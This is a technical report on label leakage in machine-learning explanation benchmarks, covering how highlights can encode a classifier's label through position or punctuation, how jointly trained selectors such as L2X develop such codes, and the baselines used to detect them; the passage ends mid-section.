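# Label leakage in explanation benchmarks: explanations that encode the class label, and the baselines and controls that detect them

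## What is an explanation benchmark, and what counts as leaking the label?

An explanation benchmark is a standard test that scores explanations of a machine-learning model's decisions. The model is usually a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as texts or images into a fixed set of classes, and an explanation is an account of why it put an input in a particular class. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can read the reasons for a decision directly from those numbers. Researchers have therefore built many methods that produce explanations and many tests that compare these methods. A large share of the tests are based on the idea that a good explanation should let whoever sees it work out what the classifier decided.

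An explanation can give away a decision without explaining it. This is called label leakage, and it occurs when the explanation reveals the class through something other than the evidence it displays.

### A film-review classifier and its explanations

For example, a classifier might read a film review and output "positive" or "negative", with a probability that expresses its confidence. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, trained one on reviews from the website IMDb, and it classified 93.5% of the test reviews correctly. Each review has a true label, which is the correct class, and a predicted label, which is the class the classifier assigned. For this classifier, the two labels differ on about one test review in fifteen.

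The usual explanation for such a verdict is a highlight explanation, a subset of the input, which here means some of the review's words. For a negative verdict, these might be "poorly acted" and "slow-moving". The explainer is the method, model or person that produces the explanation. A highlight consists of a selection, which is the set of positions the explainer chose in the review, and values, which are the words at those positions.

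Many explainers score every word, and the researcher keeps the highest-scoring ones. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which deletes random words from the review, runs the classifier on many of these altered copies and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. The linear model's weights become the scores. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which moves in small steps from a blank reference input to the real one and adds up how sensitive the output is to each word at each step. Attention scores are weights that many networks already compute when they combine information from different words.

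Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain anything. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights often do not correlate with gradient-based scores, and that very different weights can yield the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the answer depends on how explanation is defined.

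The cut-off matters when comparing methods, since a longer highlight contains more of the review. Pruthi and colleagues kept the top 10% of words for every method. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the same difficulty with explanations built from single words, pairs of words and longer spans. These contain different amounts of text, which affects their faithfulness scores and makes them hard to compare directly.

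Explanations can also be written in prose, such as "the reviewer found the plot slow and the acting poor". Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) call these "rationales" in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* and note that language models now write most of them. Much of the older literature uses "rationale" for a highlighted snippet, so "written explanation" is less ambiguous. Poché and colleagues also study concept explanations, which translate a network's internal computations into concepts a person can recognise.

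### Why researchers built benchmarks

Different methods highlight different words, even for the same review and classifier. Pruthi and colleagues took the top 10% of words under seven methods and measured how much the selections overlapped. Two random selections of that size would share 0.10 of their words. Most pairs of methods shared between 0.11 and 0.30, and LIME's overlap with one of the gradient methods was 0.11, barely above chance. Only integrated gradients and layer conductance, a related technique, had a much higher overlap, at 0.49.

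*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 18 of the 25 practitioners questioned look carefully at the order of the top features. Participants considered two explanations to disagree if they had different top features, a different feature order or a flipped sign. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites median rank correlations below 0.5 across six methods and four benchmarks, but argues that disagreement is informative only between methods meant to compute the same quantity. Many methods are meant to compute different quantities, so disagreement between them is not necessarily a sign of failure.

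Some of the disagreement comes from biases in the methods themselves. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained classifiers on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so the explanations should not have favoured any token or position. But with one of the two network types, the plain gradient method consistently favoured the start of the sequence, while integrated gradients was more even across positions but favoured full stops over commas. A position bias like this would leak the label only if the favoured position changed with the class.

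Looking at the highlights cannot show which method is right, although for years many methods were proposed with little more than a few hand-picked examples as support. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that anyone who knew what mattered to the model would not need to estimate it. There is no known correct explanation to compare against, so benchmarks measure something that should follow if an explanation is right.

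### The main test designs

In most designs, the consequence is a prediction made by an evaluator, the model or person that receives the explanation and tries to predict the label. A test-time explanation is one the evaluator sees for the same example on which it is scored. In deletion tests, the evaluator doesn't see the highlight itself, but the highlight still counts as a test-time explanation because it determines which parts of the input the evaluator sees.

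| Design | Evaluator | Test-time explanation? | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the label from the explanation alone | A simple model trained on explanations, or a person | Yes, and little or nothing else | High accuracy |
| Predict the label from input plus explanation | A person or a model | Yes, beside the input | Better accuracy than without the explanation |
| Sufficiency | The explained classifier, unchanged | Yes, as the only input | Confidence holds up |
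| Comprehensiveness | The explained classifier, unchanged | Yes, as a gap in the input | Confidence falls |
| Delete and retrain | A new model, trained on inputs with the highlighted part removed | Yes, as a gap in the input | Accuracy falls |
| Teach a student | A model or person that has studied explained examples | No | Better accuracy than a student taught without explanations |

*The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) is the purest version of the first design. A classifier predicts a label for a review. An explainer with access to that prediction passes a few words to a "layperson", typically a simple linear model that ignores word order. The layperson predicts the label from those words, without access to the review. The score, called the communication success rate, is the share of test examples on which the layperson's prediction matches the classifier's.

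When the evaluator also has the input, the task is called forward simulation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes the original form, in which people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. The task measures simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's output. The important comparison is between predictions made with and without explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes this comparison with both human users and language-model judges.

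Sufficiency and comprehensiveness need no observer at all. Their standard definitions come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, film reviews among them, in which people have marked the passages that support each label. Let x be the whole input, r the highlighted part, and m(·) the probability that the classifier gives to the class it predicted for x. Then:

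- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

In an example from *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023), a classifier rates "I like this movie. The acting is great." as positive with probability 0.7. Without the highlighted words the probability drops to 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. If the highlighted words alone got 0.65, sufficiency would be 0.05. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the probability a lot, and low sufficiency, because it gives nearly the same probability as the whole review. For methods that rank words, DeYoung and colleagues average each score over highlights of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

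Papers use different signs for sufficiency. Pruthi and colleagues keep the original ERASER sign, under which lower values are better. Hsia and colleagues state that they reverse the subtraction so that a higher number means a better explanation. For attention highlights on film reviews, Pruthi and colleagues report a sufficiency of 0.11 and Hsia and colleagues report −0.11. Both figures mean that the classifier lost 0.11 of its confidence, on average, when it saw only the highlighted words. This report uses the ERASER sign.

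Neither score separates the effect of lost evidence from the effect of unfamiliar input. The classifier learned from whole reviews, and a review reduced to scattered words is unlike anything in its training, so its confidence may drop for either reason. Hooker and colleagues measured how large the effect of unfamiliar input can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in images from ImageNet, a large picture collection, with an uninformative constant value, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A classifier trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there.

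Their remedy is a delete-and-retrain design called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They delete the pixels that a method ranks highest from every training and test image, then train a new network on the altered images. They take a steep fall in accuracy as a sign that the method identified the important pixels. The drawback is that the network being tested is no longer the one that the method explained.

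Pruthi and colleagues provide explanations only during training. A student model trains on reviews, the classifier's outputs and, in one condition, the classifier's explanations. It then predicts the classifier's outputs on new reviews without seeing explanations. The value of the explanations is the gain in agreement with the classifier over a student trained without them. Poché and colleagues use a similar setup with language models, whose prompts contain explained examples followed by new examples without explanations.

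### Faithfulness and plausibility

These scores stand in for faithfulness, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Faithfulness can't be observed directly. It is often discussed alongside plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that an explanation can be convincing regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation is faithful.

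An explanation can be faithful to the model without being plausible to people, and vice versa. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME highlighted words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. These words make no sense as evidence about religion, but they were a good clue to how the classifier worked, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". Conversely, a text generator trained on human-written explanations can produce fluent reasons that may not reflect how the model made its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg consider plausible but unfaithful explanations potentially the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on a predicted risk of reoffending and mistakes a persuasive explanation for the real one.

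The ERASER results show that measures of plausibility and faithfulness can rank methods differently. On film reviews, attention rankings agreed better than LIME with the passages people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect), but LIME had the better comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). Agreement with human highlights measures plausibility, while deletion scores such as comprehensiveness are meant to measure faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues call the right way to measure faithfulness an open question. Jacovi and Goldberg add that perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, because every explanation simplifies, and that it is more sensible to measure degrees of it.

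### Which label leaks

A test of faithfulness concerns the predicted label. If the classifier mistakes a positive review for a negative one, the explanation should account for that mistake, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human-supplied true labels out of such tests. Treviso and Martins use the predicted label, as do the ERASER scores, but Kamp and colleagues describe their versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness as changes in the probability of the true label.

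The difference is easy to miss when the classifier is accurate, because an evaluator that ignores the explanation and judges only the review will match most of the classifier's predictions. So when Pruthi and colleagues used people as the students, they chose reviews so that the classifier misclassified about half of them.

The two leaks also have different sources. An explainer can leak the true label beyond what the review reveals only if it has access to that label. *Don't be fooled* (2023) examines methods that compute an explanation for a given class. If that class is the true one, the top-ranked features can predict it better than the entire input does. The paper also proves that this cannot happen when a method sees only the input, because the explanation then depends on the true label only through the input and so holds no more information about the label than the input does.

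That proof does not rule out leaking the predicted label. The classifier computes this label from the review, so an explainer that sees only the review can run the classifier and arrange its highlights to encode the label.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical explainer that leaks a different kind of information, namely whether the classifier's prediction matches the true label. It highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when the classifier is wrong. Users who see the prediction and the highlights make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with the classifier's reasoning. If there are only two classes, users can work out the true label from the prediction and the highlights.

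### Evidence and code

An explanation can predict the label without leaking it. "Dreadful" is a good highlight for a negative verdict because dreadful films get negative reviews, so an evaluator who guesses "negative" from that word is using evidence. Hsia and colleagues give the example of an explainer that highlights a full stop for every positive verdict and a comma for every negative one. Nearly every review contains both marks, so neither is evidence about the film, but an evaluator that has learned the code will still recover every verdict.

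The word "dreadful" itself carries information about the label, whereas the punctuation carries it through selection, because the explainer picked the comma when it could have picked the full stop. A highlight is an encoding explanation if the selection predicts the label beyond what the selected values predict. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) gives a formal condition that rules this out, roughly that learning who chose the words should not change the odds of the label. The simplest codes use position alone, as in the trivial explanation, which marks the first words of the review for one class and the next words for the other.

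A highlight can contain real evidence and still encode the label. In one review that Pruthi and colleagues reproduce, the reviewer reports the critics' view that a film is "unfunny and dreadfully boring", then says the critics could not be more wrong and ends with "this is one to see". An explainer that is given the verdict and selects words to match it could highlight the ending after a positive verdict and the critics' insults after a negative one. Either highlight would consist of real sentiment words, and a person would find it convincing. But the review contains both passages, and the verdict would determine which one the evaluator saw.

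## How can highlighting fixed positions earn a perfect score?

A highlight can reveal the predicted label purely through its position. For example, Pruthi and colleagues use a trivial explanation as a baseline. It marks the first k% of a review's words when the classifier predicts "positive" and the next k% when it predicts "negative", regardless of what the review says.

Suppose a review has 100 words and k is 10. The highlight covers words 1 to 10 if the classifier predicts positive and words 11 to 20 if it predicts negative. The evaluator can then recover the prediction without reading the words, by answering "positive" if the highlight includes word 1 and "negative" otherwise. This works even if the ten words describe the reviewer's trip to the cinema, or praise a film that the classifier rated negative. It also works for any classifier, even one that picks labels at random.

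The perfect score is for recovering the classifier's predicted label. An evaluator using this rule would repeat all of the classifier's mistakes, so it would match the true label only as often as the classifier does.

Even one word is enough. Pruthi and colleagues mention a variant that marks the first token (a word or punctuation mark) for one output and the second token for the other. An earlier version appears in Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, where the highlight is the first word of the text for one class and the last word for the other. They point out that this code meets a formal requirement for a good highlight, namely that the label should be as predictable from the highlight R as from the whole text X:

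p(Y | R) = p(Y | X)

Here Y is the label. If the text completely determines the label, so does the choice of whether to highlight the first or last word. The highlight is also as short as possible, which was another of the usual requirements. A highlight can meet both requirements even if the highlighted word has nothing to do with the label.

The position of a highlight can signal far more than two classes. Giving each class its own block of 10% of the text allows ten classes. If the explainer can mark any ten words out of 100, there are about 17 trillion possible highlights.

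### Other ways to carry the label

| Carrier | Example | Classes it can signal |
|---|---|---|
| Position | First tenth for positive, second tenth for negative | Ten, with separate tenths |
| Token identity | A full stop for positive, a comma for negative | One for each token that every input contains |
| Presence of a token | A full stop somewhere in the highlight for positive, none for negative | Two with one token, four with two, eight with three |
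| Number of words | One word for positive, two for negative | Up to 100 in a 100-word review |
| Wording | A written explanation that names the class | As many as there are names |

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) also describes the punctuation code. This code depends on the input more than the position code does, because it fails on a review with no comma. A code based on the number of highlighted words fails when the benchmark fixes the length of the highlight, as the one by Pruthi and colleagues does.

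Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, give an example of the presence code from a trained system. The selector, which chooses the highlight, picked out one full stop in a review that is positive about a beer's appearance. If highlights for negative reviews leave out the full stop, its presence alone gives the label. Liu and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example, so it doesn't show how common the code is.

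*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* lists other features that can encode the label, including the number of capital letters in the highlight and the distance between dashes. It also describes a "default class", which the explainer indicates by omitting the signals for all the other classes, so a code for three classes needs only two signals.

The same trick works with images. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical set of images of boats and islands in which sea and sky are equally common in both classes. A selector that shows only sea for boats and only sky for islands lets the evaluator identify the class every time, even though neither sea nor sky is evidence for either class.

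A code can also use words that look relevant. Yu and colleagues trained a selector and a predictor together to judge a beer's appearance from reviews, and penalised highlights that covered more than 20% of the text. The selector tended to choose colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". Most of these reviews begin by describing the colour, so the two models could use some colours to stand for "positive" and others for "negative". The predictor reached 76.4% accuracy on held-out reviews, against 82.3% for a model that read the full text. Yu and colleagues treat the colour words as a sign of a code that fitted the training data but transferred poorly. But colour may also be weak evidence about appearance, and the accuracy figures alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

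### The communication game

The clearest setting for studying such codes is Treviso and Martins' game, in which a layperson L tries to recover a classifier C's prediction from a few words chosen by an explainer E. Besides the input and the prediction, the explainer sometimes receives the classifier's internal representation, which is the set of numbers the classifier computes on the way to its prediction. The message is a bag of words, meaning a collection of words from the input with no record of their order. If xₙ is the n-th of N test inputs, the communication success rate (CSR) is

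CSR = (1/N) Σ [C(xₙ) = L(E(xₙ, C(xₙ)))]

The square bracket is 1 if the layperson's label matches the classifier's and 0 otherwise. If the layperson recovers 197 predictions out of 200, the CSR is 98.5%. The true label does not appear in the formula. The prediction C(xₙ) appears twice, once as the answer and once as an input to the explainer, so by the formula alone, an explainer that passes the answer on can earn a perfect score.

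Treviso and Martins first tested existing methods such as attention and gradients. In those tests, only the layperson learned, using the messages the method produced. They then trained an explainer and a layperson together, so that each could adapt to the other to raise the success rate. Because the pair might settle on a trivial code, they took three precautions.

They began by banning 127 English stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of") from the messages. This removes many convenient signals, but a list of words does not by itself exclude full stops or commas. The number of words in a message could also still vary. Messages had at most five words for IMDb film reviews and four for the other dataset, and averaged fewer than three for both.

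They also limited how often the explainer saw the prediction, gradually changing the probability during training until it reached 20%. Results from Yu and colleagues suggest why this matters. When their selector could mark 10% of a beer review, giving it a predicted label made its highlights better at conveying the label, raising accuracy from 82.05% to 87.10%. But the highlights matched what people considered the evidence less closely, and the share of highlighted words that human annotators had also marked fell from 86.14% to 68.37%.

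Treviso and Martins found a similar trade-off when they varied the final probability. On film reviews, the success rate rose from 93.0% with no access to the prediction to 99.9% with constant access. Meanwhile, the Shannon entropy of the explainer's vocabulary, which is low when the same few words recur, fell from 6.16 to 3.72. In bits, that is equivalent to going from about 70 equally frequent words to about 13. Ordinary attention highlights scored 9.38, equivalent to more than 600 words. Treviso and Martins chose 20% as a compromise, which kept the entropy at 6.05.

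The last precaution was a faithfulness term in the training objective. The explainer had to predict the classifier's internal representation, and training penalised the squared difference between the two. This term encourages the explainer to process the text as the classifier does, but it does not directly control which words go into the message. An explainer could therefore predict the representation well and still choose its words as a code.

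### What people could decode

Treviso and Martins tested whether the messages made sense to people, using 200 examples each from the IMDb reviews and from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. In SNLI, the classifier decides whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. The message contains words from the premise, and the layperson also sees the whole hypothesis. Two annotators per dataset saw the messages as jumbled word clouds and could tick a box if they were unsure.

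| Explainer | Predictions recovered by a machine | Predictions recovered by people | Messages on which people were unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, attention | 93.0% | 89.25% | 23% |
| IMDb, jointly trained | 98.5% | 96.75% | 12% |
| SNLI, attention | 76.5% | 72.0% | 25% |
| SNLI, jointly trained | 93.5% | 58.0% | 65% |

On film reviews, training the explainer and the machine together helped people as well as the machine. The messages include "great excellent" for a positive review and "bland badly something" for a negative one, which people can understand without training. This suggests the code the two models learned was mostly ordinary English.

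That doesn't rule out leakage, since the explainer may have picked sentiment words to fit a prediction it already had. The scores against the true label suggest this. With attention messages, people matched the prediction and the true label about equally often (89.25% and 88.25%). With the jointly trained explainer's messages, they matched the prediction on 96.75% of reviews but the true label on only 89.25%. These messages apparently conveyed the classifier's prediction well even when it was wrong. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should do the same, so the success rate can't distinguish a faithful explanation from a one-sided selection of words.

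The SNLI results look more like a private code, in which the two models may have come to associate certain words with certain labels in a way that means nothing to an outsider. Joint training raised the machine's score by 17 points compared with attention messages for the same classifier, but lowered people's by 14. In one example, the premise describes a woman with a blond ponytail riding a horse inside a fence with a cow, and the hypothesis is "The woman is riding a horse." The explainer sent "cow", "horse", "fence" and "inside". The machine correctly recovered the prediction of entailment from these words, although they omit both the woman and the riding.

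But the gap of 35.5 points has other possible causes, and some of them probably account for part of it:

- The annotators' task was to give the label of each example, not to guess what the classifier had said. The classifier was right on only about 78% of SNLI test examples, so a person who always gave the true label would recover only about 78% of its predictions. The annotators did in fact match the true label more often than the prediction, at 70% against 58%.
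- The machine could learn from the hypothesis. A machine layperson that saw the hypothesis and no message at all still recovered about 74% of predictions, because the hypotheses in SNLI contain statistical clues to the label. It had a training set of 549,000 pairs in which to find them, while the annotators had no comparable training.
- The messages were short, with 2.8 words on average against four for attention. This may help to explain why people were so often unsure, but it can't explain why the machine did so well.

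A gap between machine and human accuracy can also appear when the explainer and the layperson were not trained together. In one such case, the classifier used a sparser form of attention, which gives many words a weight of exactly zero. The machine recovered 88.0% of its SNLI predictions from the top words, and people recovered 68.25%. The comparison is loose because the classifier is different, and its attention could have developed its own code during training. Still, the result is a reason not to attribute the whole 35.5 points to a code between explainer and layperson.

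Giving the explainer more access to the prediction raised the machine's SNLI score from 80.7% with no access to 93.4% at the chosen setting and 97.5% with constant access. Because people's scores fell, a partly private code is the most likely explanation. An experiment could test this by letting people study several hundred messages alongside the classifier's predictions before testing them on new ones. If they then scored as well as the machine, the messages must have contained a regularity that people could learn but not guess.

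### Would the trivial explanation win this game?

Pruthi and colleagues write that their trivial explanation would get a perfect score in Treviso and Martins' game. They give no results to support this, and the game's rules make it doubtful.

The layperson receives the highlight as a bag of words. For the 100-word review, that would be ten words in no particular order, with nothing to indicate whether they were words 1 to 10 or words 11 to 20. The layperson therefore could not apply the rule "answer positive if the highlight includes word 1".

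The ten words would still carry some information. They might express an opinion, and reviews may tend to open with words, such as "I saw this", that differ from the ones that follow. A layperson trained on many such messages could therefore do somewhat better than it does with random words, which already let it recover 67.3% of predictions on IMDb. But it is very unlikely to get a perfect score, because it would have to tell the opening from the next few words in every review using only a list of the words.

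A token code avoids this problem. Treviso and Martins' linear layperson adds up a weight for each word it receives. Suppose a full stop has a weight of +1 for "positive" and a comma has −1. If the explainer sends one full stop for every positive prediction and one comma for every negative prediction, the layperson gets every answer right, provided that each review contains both marks. The bag-of-words format allows this, and some of the attention messages that Treviso and Martins print contain full stops. Elsewhere in their paper, Pruthi and colleagues describe this code as something the game's players could learn. Their criticism of the game is sound, but it depends on the punctuation code, because the position code would score perfectly only if the layperson could see where the words came from.

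### The evaluator has to be able to read the code

A code for the label earns a high score only if the evaluator receives the feature that carries the code and either already links that feature to the label or can learn to. The bag-of-words layperson can learn from the explanations but doesn't receive word positions. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests use the original classifier as the evaluator, which receives the words in order but learns nothing from the explanations.

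Pruthi and colleagues ran these two tests on both the trivial explanation and random words:

| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Random | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.06 | 0.32 |

A highlight that encodes every prediction scores the same, to two decimal places, as one chosen at random. The classifier's training never linked an isolated opening to the label "positive". Given only words 1 to 10, the classifier processes them as an odd, short review, and its confidence falls by 0.29 on average. Its confidence barely falls when it is given the other 90 words, because they contain nearly all the original evidence.

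Whether a highlight is sufficient also depends on whose prediction is used. The position code satisfies Yu and colleagues' condition, p(Y | R) = p(Y | X), which concerns what an ideal reader could infer from the highlight. The measured score instead uses the confidence of one particular classifier, which cannot decode the highlight.

An evaluator that trains on the explanations is much more vulnerable to label leakage. Liu and colleagues explain this with conditional probability. Suppose there are 100 reviews, 50 of them positive, and every review contains both a comma and a full stop. In the original data, the probability that a review is positive given that it contains a comma is 0.5, so the comma is uninformative. But the evaluator receives only the tokens that the selector picks. If the selector picks a comma for every negative review and a full stop for every positive one, the probability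 of "positive" given a comma is 0. The selector has created a correlation that was not in the data, and the evaluator will learn it through ordinary training.

When the selector and evaluator are both learning, a chance correlation can develop into a code for the label. If full stops happen to appear slightly more often in the highlights of positive reviews, the evaluator learns to associate them with the positive label. The selector then does better by highlighting full stops in positive reviews, which strengthens the correlation and makes it easier for the evaluator to learn.

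However, high accuracy on the training examples is not enough to show that a code exists. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a predictor on random fragments making up 10% of each beer review. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little sentiment. Liu and colleagues conclude that the first predictor had learned to rely on irrelevant patterns. Its accuracy did not carry over well to new reviews, as expected if it had memorised chance patterns in the training set. A code that follows a consistent rule, like the trivial explanation, would work just as well on new reviews.

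Some evaluators can decode the label from an explanation without any training. A person can apply the position rule after being told it once, and a language model already knows what class names mean. Poché and colleagues demonstrated this with a language model as the student. They replaced the class names, which include occupations such as "surgeon", with labels such as "Class_0", so that the model would have to rely on the explanations. They then added a baseline whose explanations only name the predicted class, for example by linking "Class_0" to the concept "surgeon". This baseline scored higher than every real concept method they tested.

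The student had no explanations at test time, but those it had already seen revealed which real class each anonymous label stood for, so it could classify the new texts without them. Poché and colleagues add that removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, since a synonym or description can identify the class just as well.

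## Do real explanation methods leak the label?

Researchers designed the trivial explanation to leak the predicted label, but some published explanation methods have developed similar codes during training without anyone intending it. Other methods, including the widely used LIME and SHAP, can leak a label by selecting one-sided evidence for it.

The clearest evidence of learned codes comes from methods that train a selector and a predictor together. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) examined two of these methods, L2X (2018) and INVASE (2019). Such methods are appealing because they are faster than LIME, which has to run the classifier on many altered copies of each input. A trained selector produces a highlight in a single step.

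### How joint training produces a code

The selector is a neural network that receives the whole input x and outputs a selection s, which is a one or a zero for each feature. A masking step m then replaces every feature marked zero with a blank. The predictor, a second network, receives only the masked input m(x, s) and outputs a probability for each class. Training adjusts both networks to maximise the average, over the training examples, of

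log q(y | m(x, s)) − λR(s)

Here y is the label and q is the probability the predictor assigns to y, so the first term is highest when the predictor is confident and right. R(s) is a penalty that grows with the number of selected features, and λ sets its weight. INVASE uses this kind of penalty, while L2X fixes the number of selected features in advance. The label can be the true label from a dataset or the output of another classifier being explained.

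The formula rewards accurate predictions and short highlights. It contains no term for how the predictor reaches its answer, so a prediction based on which features are visible earns as much as one based on what they contain. With pictures of handwritten digits, a code could work like this:

1. The selector receives the whole picture. It is a neural network, so it can learn to recognise that the digit is a 7.
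2. It selects one pixel, which it selects for every 7 and for no other digit.
3. The predictor receives a picture in which everything except that pixel is blank. The blank is a special marker that no real pixel can equal, so the predictor can tell which pixel was left.
4. During training, this pixel was visible only when the digit was a 7, so the predictor answers "7", whatever the pixel's brightness.

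The selector classifies the input, and the predictor only decodes the result. After training, the selector has no access to the true label, so it can pass on only its own prediction, which may be wrong. If the two networks are used to explain another classifier, the selector learns to imitate that classifier, and the highlights leak the label it predicts.

### One feature is enough

Jethani and colleagues prove that this kind of code is the highest-scoring solution when the input fully determines the label, every extra feature increases the penalty, and there are no more classes than features. Under these conditions, the best solution selects at most one feature per example.

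The proof is a counting argument. A selector that picks at most one feature can choose any of the D features or none, which gives D + 1 possible selections. If there are no more than D + 1 classes, each class can have its own selection, and the predictor can decode every label perfectly. A second feature would then add to the penalty without improving the predictions. An MNIST digit image has 784 pixels, so there are 785 possible selections for ten classes.

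A related result covers inputs whose label is uncertain. Each selection can then stand for a set of probabilities, such as 70% for a 7 and 30% for a 1. MNIST allows 307,721 selections of up to two pixels, so the selector could encode its uncertainty in fine detail.

These results describe the best solution in theory, but training may not find it. Jethani and colleagues checked what happens in practice by training L2X on 60,000 MNIST pictures and testing it on another 10,000. They tried highlights of 1, 5, 15, 50, 100 and 200 pixels, and kept the smallest that brought accuracy within 5% of a classifier given the whole picture. A single pixel was enough for the predictor to identify 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for the classifier given all 784. An evaluator trained separately, and so not exposed to the code, identified only 11.4% from the same pixels, about the same as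 guessing.

The evidence against INVASE on this task is weaker. Its predictor reached 93.1%, but its highlights covered much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation. They also built BASE-X, a comparison method with the same joint objective but a different training procedure. It selected few or no pixels for some digits, such as 1 and 7, so an almost empty highlight could itself identify the digit.

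Jethani and colleagues repeated the comparison on chest X-rays, where the task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones. L2X classified 75.0% of the X-rays correctly, compared with 78.0% for a classifier that received the full images. Two radiologists then ranked the highlights of four methods on 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. L2X had the worst average rank, 3.57, and INVASE averaged 2.85. REAL-X, the team's own method, which trains its predictor separately from its selector, had the best, 1.08. Such rankings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Still, the L2X predictor was nearly as accurate with its highlights as a classifier with the whole image, while the radiologists found little in those highlights that would support a diagnosis.

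### Missing control-flow features

Joint training can also hide a control-flow feature, which matters for every prediction because it determines which other inputs decide the label. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood test for heart injury, in patients who arrive at hospital with chest pain. If the result is abnormal, heart imaging may be the best guide to the risk of death. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more informative.

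An explanation of the predicted risk should therefore include troponin for every patient. But the selector can leave it out by highlighting the heart imaging when troponin is abnormal and the chest X-ray when it is normal. The choice of scan then reveals the troponin result, so the predictor can still apply the right rule. Leaving troponin out scores better on the training objective because the predictions are just as accurate and the highlight is one feature shorter. Jethani and colleagues prove that the same is true whenever each branch of the decision uses its own distinct set of features. A doctor reading the highlights would not learn that the prediction depended on troponin.

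They tested this on three artificial datasets, each with eleven random numbers per example. The sign of the eleventh number determined which of two formulas produced the label, and the two formulas used different numbers. A correct explanation would always include the eleventh. The table gives the share of examples in which each method selected it:

| Method | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
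| L2X | 24.3% | 31.2% | 61.5% |
| INVASE | 41.1% | 47.2% | 37.6% |
| REAL-X | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In theory, the jointly trained methods should never have selected the eleventh number. Jethani and colleagues suggest that INVASE sometimes did because its training was incomplete, and L2X because it could select more numbers than it needed. Consistent with this explanation, L2X did best on the third dataset, where it selected five numbers although each formula used only four.

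Accuracy did not reveal the problem. On the first dataset, INVASE omitted the control-flow feature more than half the time, yet it predicted 71.3% of the labels correctly, compared with 70.1% for REAL-X. However, 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected on that dataset were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) extend the argument in *Hide&Seek* to what they call switch features, which matter only through the range their value falls in. Suppose an ice cream stall makes sales only when the temperature is at least 25°C. The selector can hide the temperature on every warm day and show it on every cold one. The predictor then learns that a blank means "warm" and gets every answer right. If 60% of days are warm, the explanation omits the temperature on 60% of days, although nothing else affects sales.

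Ellinson and colleagues derived a lower bound on how often this leakage leads a method to misidentify important features, and the rate they observed was often close to that bound. They attribute the problem to the fixed blank, which lets the predictor detect exactly what is missing. Their method fills the gaps with random values drawn from the data, and they found no leakage when they tested it.

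A selection can reveal hidden values even when the visible ones are relevant. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give an example in which the label is the sum of two independent features, each either 0 or 1. The selector shows only the first feature if both are 1, only the second if exactly one of them is 1, and neither if both are 0. The predictor can get the sum right every time, although it never receives both features. It can also reconstruct whatever is hidden. For example, if it receives a 1 in the second position, the first feature must be 0.

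### Earlier evidence from text

Text researchers had noticed the problem before 2021. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced a jointly trained selector and predictor for text in 2016. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu and colleagues found signs of a code in its highlights, including the colour words in beer reviews, and called the failure "degeneration". They reasoned that it could be detected by training a new predictor on the words a highlight leaves out. If the highlight is only a code, most of the real evidence must still be in those words, so the new predictor should do well.

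They tried this on short reviews of a beer's appearance, with highlights that averaged eight words. A predictor given the full reviews predicted the true label correctly 87.1% of the time.

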